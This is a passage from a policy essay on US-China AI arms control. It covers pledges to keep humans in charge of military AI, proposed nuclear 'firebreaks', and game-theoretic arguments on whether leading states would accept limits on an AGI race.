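In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls such pledges necessary but insufficient, and proposes technical talks on "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. Even a clear pledge that both sides kept would not reduce the fear of being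 disarmed, because a person could give every order in an attack that depended on AI to find the targets.

### Why would a leading state agree?

A state that expects to win an arms race seems to have little reason to limit it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing. If each state gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, then racing is better whatever the other does. The paper rejects this view because racing alone could lead to a preventive war or an AI that nobody controls. If those dangers cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 1, a state does better to hold back when its rival does too. Each state then mainly needs to believe that the other will wait, like A and B in Schelling's table. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when self-interest might lead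 states to a moratorium on superintelligence, and traces this idea of a "trust dilemma" partly to Katzke and Futerman.

The leading state also has an interest in keeping its rival calm, because a false alarm in Moscow or Beijing could lead to an attack on its own cities. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 article, argued that working with an enemy to prevent surprise attack can be part of a sound military policy. On this view, the United States would gain from a Chinese force that could safely wait before firing, even though such a force would be harder to destroy.

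That argument won't persuade a government that believes it can soon disarm its rival and keep its advantage. It is more persuasive to one that is unsure whether its lead will last, or whether the weapons it is paying for will work. With American and Chinese AI models only months apart, both governments have good reason to be unsure. If one pulls several years ahead, it will have less to gain from a deal, and its rival will have less reason to trust its promises.
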